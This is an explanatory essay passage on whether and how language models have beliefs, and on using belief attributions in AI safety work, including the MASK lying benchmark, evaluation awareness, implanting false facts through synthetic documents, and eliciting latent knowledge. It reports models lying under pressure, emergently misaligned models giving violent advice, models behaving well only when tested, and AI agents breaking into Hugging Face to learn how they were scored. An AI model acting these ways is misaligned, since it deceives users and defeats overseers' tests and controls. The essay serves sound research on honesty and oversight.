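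At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could store 2 billion bits. We can't convert this into a number of beliefs, because a bit measures how many alternatives a piece of information rules out. Each of Nadia's yes-or-no facts took one bit, but a birthday takes about 8.5 bits because it has 365 possibilities (log₂ 365 ≈ 8.5). The same model could hold 2 billion yes-or-no facts or about 235 million birthdays, but a belief about someone's birthday isn't 8.5 times as much of a belief as one about whether a shop is open.

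A model that has stored a birthday as 10 December also has the information to answer that the birthday is in winter, isn't in June, and comes before Christmas. These answers take no further storage, although some might depend on other information already stored. But when Morris and colleagues filled models with random strings, the models used up their capacity without acquiring anything we would be inclined to call a belief, since a random string isn't about anything. A model can also store a claim it doesn't accept, such as the exact wording of a famous hoax.

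The number of facts a model can recall in a quiz depends on the questions, as with any questionnaire about beliefs. Splitting each question about a birthday into one about the month and one about the day would raise the total without changing the model. A quiz would also miss the model's false beliefs, unless the examiners counted every wrong answer as a false belief, and many wrong answers are only guesses. Storage estimates are still useful for comparing models, for instance to see whether one design stores more than another for its size.

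### Changing one fact

If a model stored its beliefs as separate items, researchers should be able to replace one without changing the rest. Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues (2022) came close to this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They corrupted the input that named a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, then restored individual activations to see which brought back the right answer. The most important activations were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Changing the weights in one such layer could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome across several wordings of the question.

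Changing a model's answer by editing its weights doesn't show that the editor found a belief and rewrote it. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the layer where causal tracing located a fact was a poor guide to which layer was best to edit. Researchers could change the model's answer by altering weights in places where the fact didn't seem to be. An edit can apparently succeed by overriding what the model has stored.

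Editing a fact in a model's weights also tends to leave its answers to related questions unchanged. Someone who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would expect to have to go to Italy to see it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) tested for such consequences with about 5,000 edits and found that prominent editing methods failed to change the related answers consistently. Stating the new fact in the context window worked better, so the models could evidently work out many of the consequences of a claim they were given. A dispositionalist would say that such an edit changes a few of the dispositions in the stereotype and leaves most of the others alone, which makes the result an in-between case at best.

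In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Stewart Slocum and colleagues measured how deeply models held implanted facts. They tested whether a model used the fact in distant contexts, such as rough numerical estimates several steps removed from it, and whether it held on to the fact when challenged or told to examine its own answer. They also used linear probes to check whether the model represented the implanted fact the way it represents facts it learned normally. Prompting and direct edits to the weights failed to implant facts deeply. Training the model on documents that a language model had written to be consistent with the false claim often worked, and many facts implanted this way behaved much like genuine knowledge. Those that contradicted basic knowledge of the world were fragile, and probes could distinguish them from what the model had learned normally.

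These tests combine behavioural and internal evidence, as the dispute with Friedman and Duede seems to require. They also show that a model can rely on a false claim, defend it and represent it the way it represents its ordinary knowledge. That is some reason to think the probes detect what a model takes to be true and not just what is true. The pattern of failures suggests that a new claim lasts only if it fits with the rest of what the model has learned. Similarly, a person would give up an odd claim about gravity sooner than one about a distant town.

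The documents used in the successful method mention a false claim in many settings and with much supporting detail, so the model also learns much of the context around the claim. It would therefore be misleading to say that the method changes one belief. Nobody could say how many beliefs Nadia changed when she learned that the library was closed, and engineers who implant a fact in a model can't count the changed beliefs either, even though they can read every one of its weights.

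## Which part of an AI system does the believing

To count an AI system's beliefs, we have to decide what has them, even if we already agree on what counts as one belief. This is rarely a problem with people, because each person has one body and one memory. But a developer can run the same weights in thousands of conversations at once, with different characters speaking in them. The believer might be the weights, an instance (the weights together with the text of one context window), a persona, or an agent made up of a model, its notes and its tools.

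### One file and a thousand conversations

Suppose a company has 50 coding agents working on one project. They all use the same weights, and each agent has 20 separate conversations, which makes 1,000 in total. Each agent keeps notes, which software copies into the context window of each of its conversations. Thirty agents have noted that a certain settings file exists, and the other 20 have never come across it, so the note is in 600 of the 1,000 context windows.

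The assistant persona speaks in every conversation. In 100 of them, including 60 with the note, the user steers the model into a second persona halfway through. Both personas rely on the note whenever it is in the context window.

| Candidate believer | Number of believers | Beliefs that the file exists |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | 1 | 0 |
| Each instance | 1,000 | 600 |
| Each persona within a conversation | 1,100 | 660 |
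| Each persona across all conversations | 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Each agent with its notes and tools | 50 | 30 |

The weights have no belief about the file because their training ended before it existed. The count in the third row is higher than in the second because 100 conversations contain two personas. In the fourth row, each persona relies on the note in some conversations and has never seen it in others, so it is unclear whether to credit either with the belief. All five rows describe the same system, and an engineer who knew exactly how it worked would still have to decide which row to use.

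### Chalmers's thread

Chalmers came to this question partly through emails from people who had talked to a language model for weeks or months and thought a new entity had emerged. They said it had beliefs and projects of its own, and often gave it a name, for which Chalmers uses "Aura" as a stand-in. He asks what these people are talking to. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) lists five things he looks for in an answer. The entity should really process what the user types and produce the replies, persist through the conversation, and be a single unified system. Its apparent beliefs and desires should be coherent, and they should be the ones we attribute to it.

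Chalmers rejects the model itself as the believer because it is an abstract mathematical function, which need not be running anywhere. It also stays the same during a conversation, and it behaves too differently in different contexts to have one coherent set of beliefs. He rejects the hardware too, because a data centre in New York might process one message and a data centre in Texas the next, and a single chip can work on many people's conversations at once.

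The next candidate is a "virtual instance", the model as it runs in one conversation on whatever hardware is available. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* recounts Chalmers's comparison with the shopping cart on Amazon's website. Computers around the world maintain the cart, but it is still real, and a customer can fill and empty it.

However, a company can switch models in the middle of a conversation, for example from a fast one to one that reasons at length. Chalmers therefore prefers what he calls a thread, a series of instances that each take over the conversation's history from the one before. If 200 of the company's 1,000 conversations switched models once, there would be 1,200 instances but still 1,000 threads. His choice fits his sympathy for psychological theories of personal identity, on which a person continues to exist through memory and other mental connections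 rather than through the same body.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that anything persists in these conversations. He compares a chatbot to a clinic where patients see a different doctor each time. Detailed notes of earlier appointments would help the new doctor, but they wouldn't make her the same person as the old one. According to the forum post, the comparison would be fair only if each new doctor had exactly the same brain and the same history of experiences as the last.

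Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch by looking at how a model works. As the network processes each token, it stores intermediate results that it can use for later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 connections to earlier tokens. That number means little by itself, but some of the connections seem to carry plans. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", activations representing "rabbit" appeared before it had written the first word of that line, and they influenced the words that led up to the rhyme.

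If the company switched models after the words "His hunger", the new model would have to process the whole text again, and it might plan to end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that changing the model replaces one mind with another, so they prefer the virtual instance to the thread. But when a conversation moves to another server running the same model, software usually rebuilds the stored results from the text almost exactly as they were. This partly supports Birch, because it shows that the text and the weights determine everything the connections carry. It also makes the doctors a poor comparison, since two doctors could understand the same notes quite differently.

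Whether we attribute beliefs to threads or to instances matters little for the settings file, because any competent model would read the same note and look in the same place. It matters more for anything a model has represented but not written down.

### A world to check beliefs against

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, argues in *Talking about Large Language Models* (2024) that the weights can't be the believer. In his example, Alice asks her friend Bob and a simple chatbot which country is south of Rwanda, and both answer Burundi. Shanahan says the bare model inside the chatbot only predicts which words are likely to come next. It completes "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little star" in the same way, and nobody would call that a belief. It also doesn't distinguish Neil Armstrong walking on the Moon from Frodo returning to the Shire, although only one of these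 happened.

Bob can look at a map, ask someone else or admit that he was wrong. Like Helton, Shanahan thinks that only something that can update its beliefs in response to evidence can have beliefs about the world. He allows that it makes sense to ask whether a whole chatbot has beliefs, but he says that a simple one doesn't, because it can only exchange text with a user. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he explains that he was concerned with the misuse of words and never meant to defend a reductionist view of these models.

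Shanahan says that a bare model's internal mechanisms can't in themselves be sensitive to whether a sentence is true. That now looks too strong, because Mendozza and Søgaard found that large models are strongly sensitive to truth. Shanahan could reply that an encyclopedia is also mostly accurate, because its writers checked the facts, but believes nothing. His requirement that a believer respond to new evidence is more convincing, and fixed weights can't meet it by themselves.

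A coding agent can respond to what it finds, for example by looking elsewhere when "config" is empty. It also sees the results of its own work, such as when a program it expected to run crashes. Shanahan's article came out before today's coding agents, but he does consider chatbots that consult sources such as Wikipedia, and says that "belief" is "a little less misleading" for them. He is more cautious about a robot called SayCan, in which a language model suggests actions and a separate module uses sensors to judge which are possible, because the model learned language from text alone and not by using it with people in a shared world.

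That difference is a good reason not to assume that an agent believes things exactly as people do, but it doesn't seem to be a good reason to deny that the agent has any beliefs about files. A dog hasn't learned language at all, yet most of us say it believes the squirrel is in the tree. The agent also shares the relevant part of the world with its human colleagues, since a colleague can move the file and the agent can find out. Shanahan's objection therefore counts against saying that the weights have beliefs, but much less against saying that the agent with its tools does.

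### Characters and personas

In 2023 Shanahan and two colleagues also proposed that chatbots engage in role play. As Beckmann and Butlin describe this view, the model can play a huge range of characters but is itself very unlike a person, and the characters are short-lived products of the role play. A statement may then belong to a character rather than to the model, as a line belongs to Hamlet rather than to the actor. Similarly, the tourist who insists that Marseille is the capital of France believes it only within the story.

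The character may not be definite. Shanahan discusses possible future robots that play a range of characters at once instead of one fixed character. Suppose a model is playing a detective and nothing has settled whether she trusts her partner. If we ask her several times from the same point, she may say yes in some runs and no in others. Then there was probably no fact about what she believed before we asked.

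Some of what a model does while playing a character is real. If a model playing a reckless hacker deletes a settings file, the file is gone, and we still need to explain why the system thought it was in the folder where it looked. But the role-play view raises a problem for anyone who attributes beliefs to a whole conversation. Congdon points out that a user can tell a model to act as a villain and its apparent beliefs will reverse at once. He doubts that attributions this easy to overturn are much use.

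Beckmann and Butlin think that some characters are more stable than role play suggests. Part of their evidence is the accidental discovery that GPT-4o, after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, gave violent and deceptive advice on unrelated subjects, while models trained on secure code did not. Later work traced this to "persona vectors", directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy. Pushing the activations along the "evil" direction makes a model behave badly on many subjects, and pushing them the other way suppresses this.

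In another study, Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles and recorded their activations. Four directions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between roles in Gemma 2 27B, compared with 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The most important direction ran from roles like teacher and librarian, which resemble the usual assistant, to roles like ghost and demon. The researchers then used a conversation that gradually led Qwen 3 32B to say it was conscious, much like Aura. Qwen's activations moved away from the assistant end as the conversation went on. When the researchers stopped the activations from moving too far, the model no longer talked like Aura.

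Beckmann and Butlin ran their own small experiment on the same model. In a conversation where it was already behaving like Aura, they altered the activations stored for its earlier words without changing the text. Then they asked it ten times who it was. It called itself a language model every time with the altered activations, and a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original ones. The experiment is preliminary, but it suggests that a persona persists partly through stored activations.

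Some evidence is directly about belief. Lampinen and colleagues found that a direction separating true claims from false ones can depend on the persona. But Sturgeon and colleagues found that models' representations of truth stayed largely the same when the models played historical figures such as Charles Darwin. Models that had become broadly malicious through training showed wider changes. Beckmann and Butlin therefore distinguish shallow roles from deeper personas. The tourist is presumably a shallow role, so the model probably still represents Paris as the capital while it writes his lines.

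This gives them two more candidates for the believer. The first is a new mind that begins whenever the persona changes during a conversation, as in the third row of the table. The main difficulty is that the new persona still has access to everything in the conversation so far. They compare the change to the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed dramatically after an iron rod went through his head. His friends said he was "no longer Gage", but most people think he was the same person with a different character.

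On the second view, a persona is one mind wherever it appears, as in the fourth row. Suppose someone becomes attached to Aura, loses her account, and manages to bring out the same persona in a new conversation. We would naturally say she has got Aura back, at least to some extent. But if two users in separate conversations tell Aura that a recent event did and didn't happen, a single mind will believe both. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times. The comparison is imperfect, because someone who changes her mind can usually remember what she used to think, while neither conversation has access to the other.

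This second view also requires personas to be separate rather than points on a smooth scale. Beckmann and Butlin find partial evidence for three such personas: the assistant, the evil one and Aura. They don't choose among these two views and the virtual instance view.

### Which candidate has the dispositions

A dispositionalist would ask which candidate has a stable pattern of the right dispositions, and for how long. The answer seems to depend on the content of the belief.

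The weights are a good candidate for holding the belief about Paris, since models answer and reason about it consistently across conversations. This tendency lasts as long as the weights do, even when nobody is running them. For the belief about the settings file, the weights tend to produce the right behaviour only once a note or a listing is in the context window. In Audi's terms, the weights have at most a disposition to believe in this case.

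An instance has the pattern for the file from the moment the listing appears. If someone clears the context, the pattern disappears, even though the instance has seen no evidence against the belief. An instance can also form views that other instances with the same weights don't share. The branching experiment in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* found that a model's beliefs change meaningfully as it reasons, so two instances that reason differently may end up with different credences.

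A change of persona should make little difference to beliefs about the file, because the listing is still in the context window and the new persona can use it. The third row of the table therefore seems to count 60 beliefs twice. But a model's claims about its own consciousness may change completely with the persona. If those claims express beliefs at all, they are more stable within a persona than within an instance.

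An agent can keep its belief about the file after someone clears the context, because it still has its notes. The belief might survive a change of model, if the new one reads the same notes and opens the same folder. The agent also includes the weights, so it has the dispositions about Paris too. This makes the agent the best candidate for the believer when we want to explain a long piece of work that depends on both general knowledge and recent discoveries. But its boundaries can be vague. If two agents edit the same notes, it may be unclear whether there are two believers or one.

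### Fragmented minds

What a person can be said to believe may also vary with the situation. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe Jack, who rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden. When asked how he knows her, he immediately says that she lives in apartment 23-H, but when asked who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. Simply saying that he believes or doesn't believe she lives there would be misleading, because he can answer one question but not the other.

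Elga and Rayo propose describing people like Jack with an "access table", which lists the information a person can use in each kind of situation. One row would show that Jack can give the apartment when he hears the name, and another that he can't give the name when he hears the apartment. The situations should be defined narrowly enough for the table to predict what he does, but broadly enough that it is more than a list of separate reactions. The table doesn't describe how his brain stores the information, so we could also make one for a creature with a completely different kind of mind.

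We could describe a language model in the same way. One row might cover conversations in which it speaks as the assistant, and another those in which it speaks as Aura. The model would then be one believer with a fragmented mind instead of several believers. This works well within a single conversation, where either persona can use what the other has learned. It works less well for the company's 1,000 conversations. Jack would probably recognize his neighbour's name when he heard it and could then use what he already knew, but an instance that has never seen the note about the settings file has nothing to recall, even if 600 others are relying on that note at the same moment.

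## Using belief attributions in AI safety

Suppose the coding agent tells a user that the settings file is in "config", and the file isn't there. If the agent is relying on an old folder listing, it has made a mistake, and a new listing will correct it. If it deleted the file and is trying to hide this, it has lied, and a new listing won't help, because the agent already has the right information. The agent writes the same sentence in both cases, so to tell the mistake from the lie, a safety team has to make a claim about what the agent believes.

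### Lies, deception and mistakes

On the usual philosophical definition, to lie is to say something you believe to be false, intending your hearer to accept it as true. The statement doesn't have to be false. If the agent thinks the file is in "backup" and says "config" to mislead the user, it lies even if a colleague has just moved the file back to "config". A badly informed speaker can say many false things and still be honest.

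An agent that deceives a user tries to give them a false belief, and it can do this with a true sentence. "I haven't opened 'config' since Monday" may be true and still leave the user thinking that the file is safe. To claim that the agent deceived the user is to attribute beliefs to both of them. We can usually find out what the user believed by asking. It is harder to show that the agent thought the user's belief was false, and if it didn't think so, it only passed on a mistake.

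Evaluation awareness is a model's belief that someone is testing it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety report that accompanies the model, lists evaluation awareness among the subjects of its alignment assessment, along with sabotage and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Evaluation awareness is a concern because a model might behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. The belief can also be false, for instance if a model mistakes a real customer for an invented one.

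A model can behave differently in tests and real use without evaluation awareness. For example, if it refuses more requests when prompts are short, and test prompts happen to be short, it will refuse more in tests even if it has no view about whether it is being tested. The words "this looks like a test" in its chain of thought aren't conclusive evidence of awareness either. The evidence would be stronger if quite different clues, such as an invented company name or an impossible date, all changed the model's behaviour in the same way, and if it drew further conclusions, such as that no real patient would follow its advice.

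Evaluation awareness also affects how we should interpret tests of lying. A model that believes only a tester who knows the truth will read its answer may say something false without intending anyone to believe it, much as an actor does.

### How MASK measures lying

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is designed to measure lying separately from error. It counts a model as lying if its statement under pressure differs from its belief, and as inaccurate if its belief differs from the truth. It treats a model's answer to a factual question as its belief if the model is under no pressure to lie and its answers to related questions agree. This test resembles Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief\*, but uses only a handful of questions.

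The benchmark has 1,500 items, of which 1,000 are public. The researchers hold back the other 500 to check whether developers have fitted their models to the public ones. Each item concerns a question with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent (it was 11.4 per cent). People wrote the pressure prompts, which are of six kinds. Some set up a situation where a well-known fact is inconvenient, and some give the model private facts and a reason to tell the user something else. Others ask the model to stand by an earlier falsehood, invent statistics, continue a draft that contains a false claim, or write disinformation.

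The prompts left out new evidence, because a model might sincerely change its mind, and names like "ABC Company", because they could reveal that nobody would be deceived. But the intent to mislead was built into the scenarios and wasn't checked for in each answer, so a model that realized nobody would be deceived could still count as lying.

Scoring an item takes three steps:

1. The model answers the pressure prompt once. Separately, it answers a neutral question about the same claim three times and, if the claim is a yes-or-no one, two related questions.
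2. Another language model reads the answers and records what each one implies about the claim.
3. A program compares the results. If the neutral answers agree with one another and the answer under pressure contradicts them, the item counts as a lie.

The researchers also labelled 150 items by hand, and their verdicts agreed with the automatic ones 86.4 per cent of the time.

The newest models in the original study came out in February 2025. These are the results for four of them. The last two columns follow from the first two.

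| Model | Honest | Lie | Evasive or no belief | Honesty score (100% minus lies) | Honest share of clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5% | 33% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0% | 18% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 51% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, had the best honesty score in the study, but its beliefs were accurate on only 23 per cent of items. It seldom lied, though it was clearly honest on few items.

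Across 27 models, those trained with more computation were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but had lower honesty scores (−0.60). The correlation with honesty is partly due to small models often having no stable belief to contradict. When Ren and colleagues removed the items on which a model had no belief, the correlation weakened but stayed negative.

They also asked GPT-4o, after it had answered a pressure prompt, whether its answer had been a lie. When evasive answers were left out, its reports matched the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6 per cent of cases. This is modest support because the follow-up question applies no pressure to lie, so the agreement may mostly show that GPT-4o answers consistently without such pressure.

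### Items without a stable belief

If a model gives different answers to the same neutral question, or its answers to the related questions are inconsistent, the researchers conclude that it has no belief about the claim. Scale Labs' *MASK*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, groups these items with evasive answers. The honesty score is the share of items without a lie, so unclear beliefs raise a model's score, as Scale Labs acknowledges.

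The test for a stable belief is strict. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a neutral question 90 per cent of the time. The chance that three answers agree is

0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.73

so about 27 such items in 100 would count as showing no belief, although the model clearly leans one way. Strictness is sensible before accusing a model of lying. But it also means that many in-between cases improve a model's score.

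Ren and colleagues' definition implies that a model without a belief can't lie. But a car salesman who assures a customer that a car has never been in an accident, when he has no idea whether it has, isn't being honest. *Smarter Models Lie Less*, a forum post, similarly objects that models could improve their scores by becoming more evasive or less consistent.

In a discussion of *The MASK Benchmark* on the website LessWrong, a reader suggested comparing only honest answers with lies, as in the last column of the table. The reply was that an appendix to the paper has a similar measure, which drops the items on which the model has no belief but keeps the evasions. Either measure removes the advantage of having no beliefs, but it scores different models on different items. It seems best to publish the shares of honest answers, lies, evasions and missing beliefs separately.

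The items with private facts have another problem. As *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* explains, researchers don't ask neutral questions for these items, which make up 274 of the 1,000 public ones, but assume that the model believes the fact because its prompt contains it. That is usually reasonable, but a model doesn't automatically believe everything in its context window. If it overlooked the line, its false answer would be a mistake, and the benchmark would record it as a lie.

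### Newer scores and what they leave out

In October 2026 the highest score on Scale Labs' leaderboard, which uses the 500 private items, was 96.28 per cent, plus or minus 0.41 points. The highest score on the same leaderboard in September 2025 was already 96.13 per cent (Scale AI, *MASK*, 2025). Claude Sonnet 4 with written reasoning scored 95.33 per cent, which is not statistically distinguishable from the top score. The leaderboard is therefore no longer much use for comparing the best models.

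A model can score 96 per cent without telling the truth 96 per cent of the time, because the score also includes items where the model gives an evasive answer or has no belief. Scale Labs reports that these make up roughly 25 to 35 per cent of items across models. If they made up 30 per cent for a model that scored 96 per cent, that model would be clearly honest on only about 66 per cent of items.

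The link between size and lying has also weakened. Of the seven newer frontier models tested in the replication, most were on or below the original trend, but two were much more honest than their training computation would predict and were also among the most accurate. So more capable models don't inevitably lie more under pressure.

MASK is better at comparing models than at identifying particular lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) used a language model to read whole conversations and judge whether the model in them had lied. Its verdicts often differed from MASK's labels, and it frequently found lies in conversations that MASK labelled honest. One likely reason is that MASK checks a single claim per item, while a reply can be right about that claim and wrong about something else. This disagreement matters when the labels are used to train a lie detector.

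The MASK benchmark measures how readily a model lies, which may differ from how well it can deceive. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), 12 models played a game in which an imposter tries to avoid detection. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had high MASK scores but won about as often as the average model when they played the imposter. The researchers call this comparison exploratory and draw no firm conclusion from it.

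*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one method of changing a model's activations raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 53.6 to 81.2 per cent. Ren and colleagues found that the same model avoided lying on 55.1 per cent of items but was clearly honest on only 24.7 per cent. The starting score of 53.6 per cent is much closer to the 55.1 per cent figure, so the score probably counts evasions as successes, and some of the improvement may come from more evasion.

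### Eliciting latent knowledge

MASK treats a model's neutral answers as its beliefs, so a model that told the same lies with or without pressure would get a perfect honesty score. We might notice lies about well-known facts, because we could check the answers. Getting honest answers about things we can't check is harder.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. They wanted a way to train a capable AI system to report what it knows, whatever form that knowledge takes inside it. "Latent" here means hidden from the people asking. Suppose a drone sends its operator a camera picture and the raw distance measurements from its laser scanner. The operator has all the drone's data but can't interpret the measurements, so the drone may know the shape of an object that she can't make out.

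*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically. It represents the world as a network of variables, with arrows from causes to effects, and adds the agent's decision and its reward. In one example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects these measurements, but no instrument records it. The developers can check answers about temperature against the report and reward the correct ones. They can't do the same for sunshine, so the reward can't depend directly on whether the sun shone.

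An answer is truthful if it is correct. It is honest if no other answer is more probable according to the agent's own model of the world. If *o* is what the agent observes, the answer *y* to a question about *Y* is honest when, for every possible answer *ŷ*,

Pr(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *ŷ* | *o*)

where the probabilities are the agent's own. A football referee who repeats a linesman's mistaken offside call is honest, since the linesmen are right 99 per cent of the time, but his call isn't truthful. A referee who wrongly thinks that his linesmen have taken bribes, and so overrules a correct call, is honest too.

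Under this definition, an honest agent gives its best guess, which it may not believe. If the agent gives sunshine a probability of 0.4, cloud 0.35 and fog 0.25, the honest answer is "sunshine", although the agent thinks it more likely than not that the sun didn't shine. Friedl and colleagues recognize that someone could understand the question differently, for example as a request for a credence, and that honesty would then need another definition.

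Some scoring rules, such as the Brier score, reward a forecaster for reporting her real credences, because she can expect the best score by stating them. But this works only if we find out what happened and she cares about the score each time. A solution to the problem of latent knowledge has to produce an agent that stays honest when nobody can check its answers or reward it.

### The impossibility result

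Rewarding true answers seems a promising way to train an honest agent. Friedl and colleagues show that if an agent is capable enough and has enough information, its honest answers will be exactly the true ones. But the reward has to come from an evaluator, either a person or an automatic system, that rewards answers matching its own best guess.

The argument assumes that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables and understand questions in the same way, and that the agent is never wrong about what it directly observes. Most importantly, it assumes that the training method does not favor any one of the agents that do as well as possible in training, so for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

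Suppose an engineer trains an agent to report whether pieces of code work. She labels every piece correctly during training, but in harder code she would miss some subtle faults that the agent can recognize.

| Code | Engineer's verdict | Honest answer | Answer that copies the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example that works | Works | Works | Works |
| Training example with a fault | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty |
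| Later example with a subtle fault | Works | Faulty | Works |

The proof compares two goals an agent might acquire: saying what is most probably true, and saying what the engineer would say.

1. The engineer makes no mistakes in training, so both goals favour the same answers there.
2. Outside training there is at least one case in which she would be wrong, and in that case the goals favour different answers.
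3. Imagine an agent that pursues the second goal perfectly in every situation. It does as well as possible in training.
4. The training method is indifferent between agents that do this well, so it may produce this agent instead of an honest one.

The engineer can't solve the problem just by adding harder code to the training examples. If she still judges it correctly, the two goals still agree. If she makes mistakes that the agent can predict, Friedl and colleagues prove that things get worse: every agent that is fully capable of earning the reward will repeat her mistakes. (Random mistakes needn't have this effect, because the agent can't learn to predict them.)

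The main result follows almost immediately from the assumption of indifference, so the important question is whether real training methods are indifferent. They may well favour some agents over others. Copying the engineer requires a model of her as well as of the code, which might make honesty easier to learn. But her errors might follow a simple pattern that is easier to learn than the truth about difficult code. Without knowing which is right, developers can't rely on training to favour honest agents.

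The title of the paper is stronger than its theorem. Friedl and colleagues show that no training method that is indifferent in this way can guarantee honesty. They don't show that a dishonest agent is likely, or that developers can't make one very unlikely. The result also wouldn't apply if the evaluator never made a mistake in any situation the agent might face, but nobody has such an evaluator.

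Developers could also base feedback on what happens inside the agent, an approach Friedl and colleagues leave for future work. If developers could detect that the agent represented the code as faulty while answering "works", they would have a reason to reject it that its answers alone don't provide. But they would have to trust their reading of the agent's beliefs in cases they couldn't check, and existing probes have often failed on new kinds of sentences. If the reading matched the agent's beliefs only in training, the original problem would return.

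### Explaining what an agent was after

Safety teams also need to attribute beliefs and desires when they investigate an incident. For example, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, judged that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how their evaluation was scored. Raphaël Millière argued that an attribution like this is justified because it predicts what would have stopped the agents.

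This is a good standard because rival explanations lead to different predictions. If the agents wanted to understand the scoring, fully explaining it at the start should have removed their reason for the break-in. If they had wanted to copy the correct answers, the explanation would have made little difference, and they would have lost interest only after learning that the answers weren't there. The attribution also includes a belief, because an agent that wants information about the scoring has a reason to look somewhere only if it thinks the information might be there.

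Investigators could test such predictions by repeating an evaluation in a closed environment and changing one condition at a time. Without such a test, a motive that fits the records is a reasonable hypothesis, but other motives may fit them too. The agents in a large group may also have had different motives.

### What each view offers a safety team

A dispositional account of belief is useful here because a safety team can observe what an agent does in many situations and expect it to act similarly in similar ones. Hume's account, which treats belief as a feeling, is of little practical use because nobody can check whether a model has that feeling.

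The conditions matter a great deal, though. Ren and colleagues gave most of their models each pressure prompt ten times and counted how many prompts produced at least one lie. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the figure rose from 26.6 per cent with one attempt to 42.1 per cent with ten. If every prompt had the same 26.6 per cent chance of producing a lie each time, ten attempts would have produced at least one lie on

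1 − 0.734¹⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

of the prompts. The model's lies were therefore concentrated on certain prompts. An average rate of lying conceals this, and a team would learn more by finding out what those prompts had in common.

Even a perfect test record gives limited assurance. If an agent tells no lies in 1,000 tests drawn at random from the situations it will face, the team can be 95 per cent confident that it lies in less than about 0.3 per cent of those situations, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. That could still mean up to 3,000 lies in a million conversations. The calculation no longer applies if users later bring the agent a new kind of task.

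Representationalists would look inside the agent for beliefs that its behaviour hides. An agent might always tell users that a file is in "config", and even open that folder while they watch, but represent the file as being in "backup". Finding that representation could expose a lie that no conversation had revealed. But researchers can check a method for reading representations only on examples where they have independent evidence of what the agent believes, so applying it to a new situation is also an extrapolation. Behavioural and internal evidence are most useful together, because misleading behaviour and a faulty reading of the agent's representations are unlikely to produce the same wrong answer by chance.

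Interpretationists attribute desires as well as beliefs, which helps a team decide how to respond to an agent's behavior. If an agent keeps opening the wrong folder because it has a false belief about where a file is, the team should give it better information. If the agent knows where the file is but wants to avoid changing it, better information won't help. Functionalists would also want to know whether the same internal state produces both what the agent says and what it does, because if different states do, a correction might change only one of them.

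### Writing down an attribution

"The agent believes the file is in 'config'" is too brief for a safety report. A usable attribution states who the believer is, what it believes, the conditions in which the team tested this, and the exceptions it found. For the coding agent, with invented figures, it might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Believer | The agent with its notes and tools, working on one project |
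| Content | The settings file is in "config" |
| Conditions tested | 200 tasks in which it had to edit the file, tell a user where it was, or predict the effect of deleting the folder |
| Exceptions found | In 9 tasks it searched "backup" first, each time after a user had mentioned restoring old files |

The exceptions are often the most informative part, and an entry that said only "95.5 per cent consistent" would omit them. Here they suggest that talk of restoring files weakens the belief or brings a different one into use, which the team could test next.

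Naming the believer can also expose an assumption. In MASK, the neutral questions come with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant", while a pressure prompt may give the model another role, such as a company's spokesperson. If each persona were a separate believer, the benchmark would compare one believer's statement with another's belief, and a difference between them wouldn't be a lie. The comparison makes more sense if the belief belongs to the model across its conversations. The finding that representations of truth stay largely the same when models play historical figures gives this view some support, but that finding might not hold for deeper changes of persona.

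This approach replaces "Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a liar" with the narrower claim that, on 26.6 per cent of 1,500 items designed to create pressure to lie, the model contradicted either the answers it gave consistently when asked neutrally or a private fact in its prompt. This is still a claim about the model's beliefs, but readers can see the evidence for it and the limits of that evidence.

### The case against mental vocabulary

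Some critics would prefer not to describe models as having beliefs. We normally use words like "lie" and "believe" about people, so they carry expectations that may not apply to a model. A person who lies usually remembers doing so, may feel guilty, and has to keep the story consistent afterward. A model that contradicts its neutral answer may do none of this. Readers who hear that it lied may imagine a hidden character with lasting plans, but a single answer isn't enough evidence for that.

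Mental vocabulary can also make people too confident. Someone told that a model is "96 per cent honest" may expect it to stay honest in new circumstances, as they would expect of an honest friend. MASK's results do not support that expectation. The critics can add that we could report the same results without mentioning belief, by saying that the model's answer under pressure contradicted its answers to neutral questions or a fact in its prompt.

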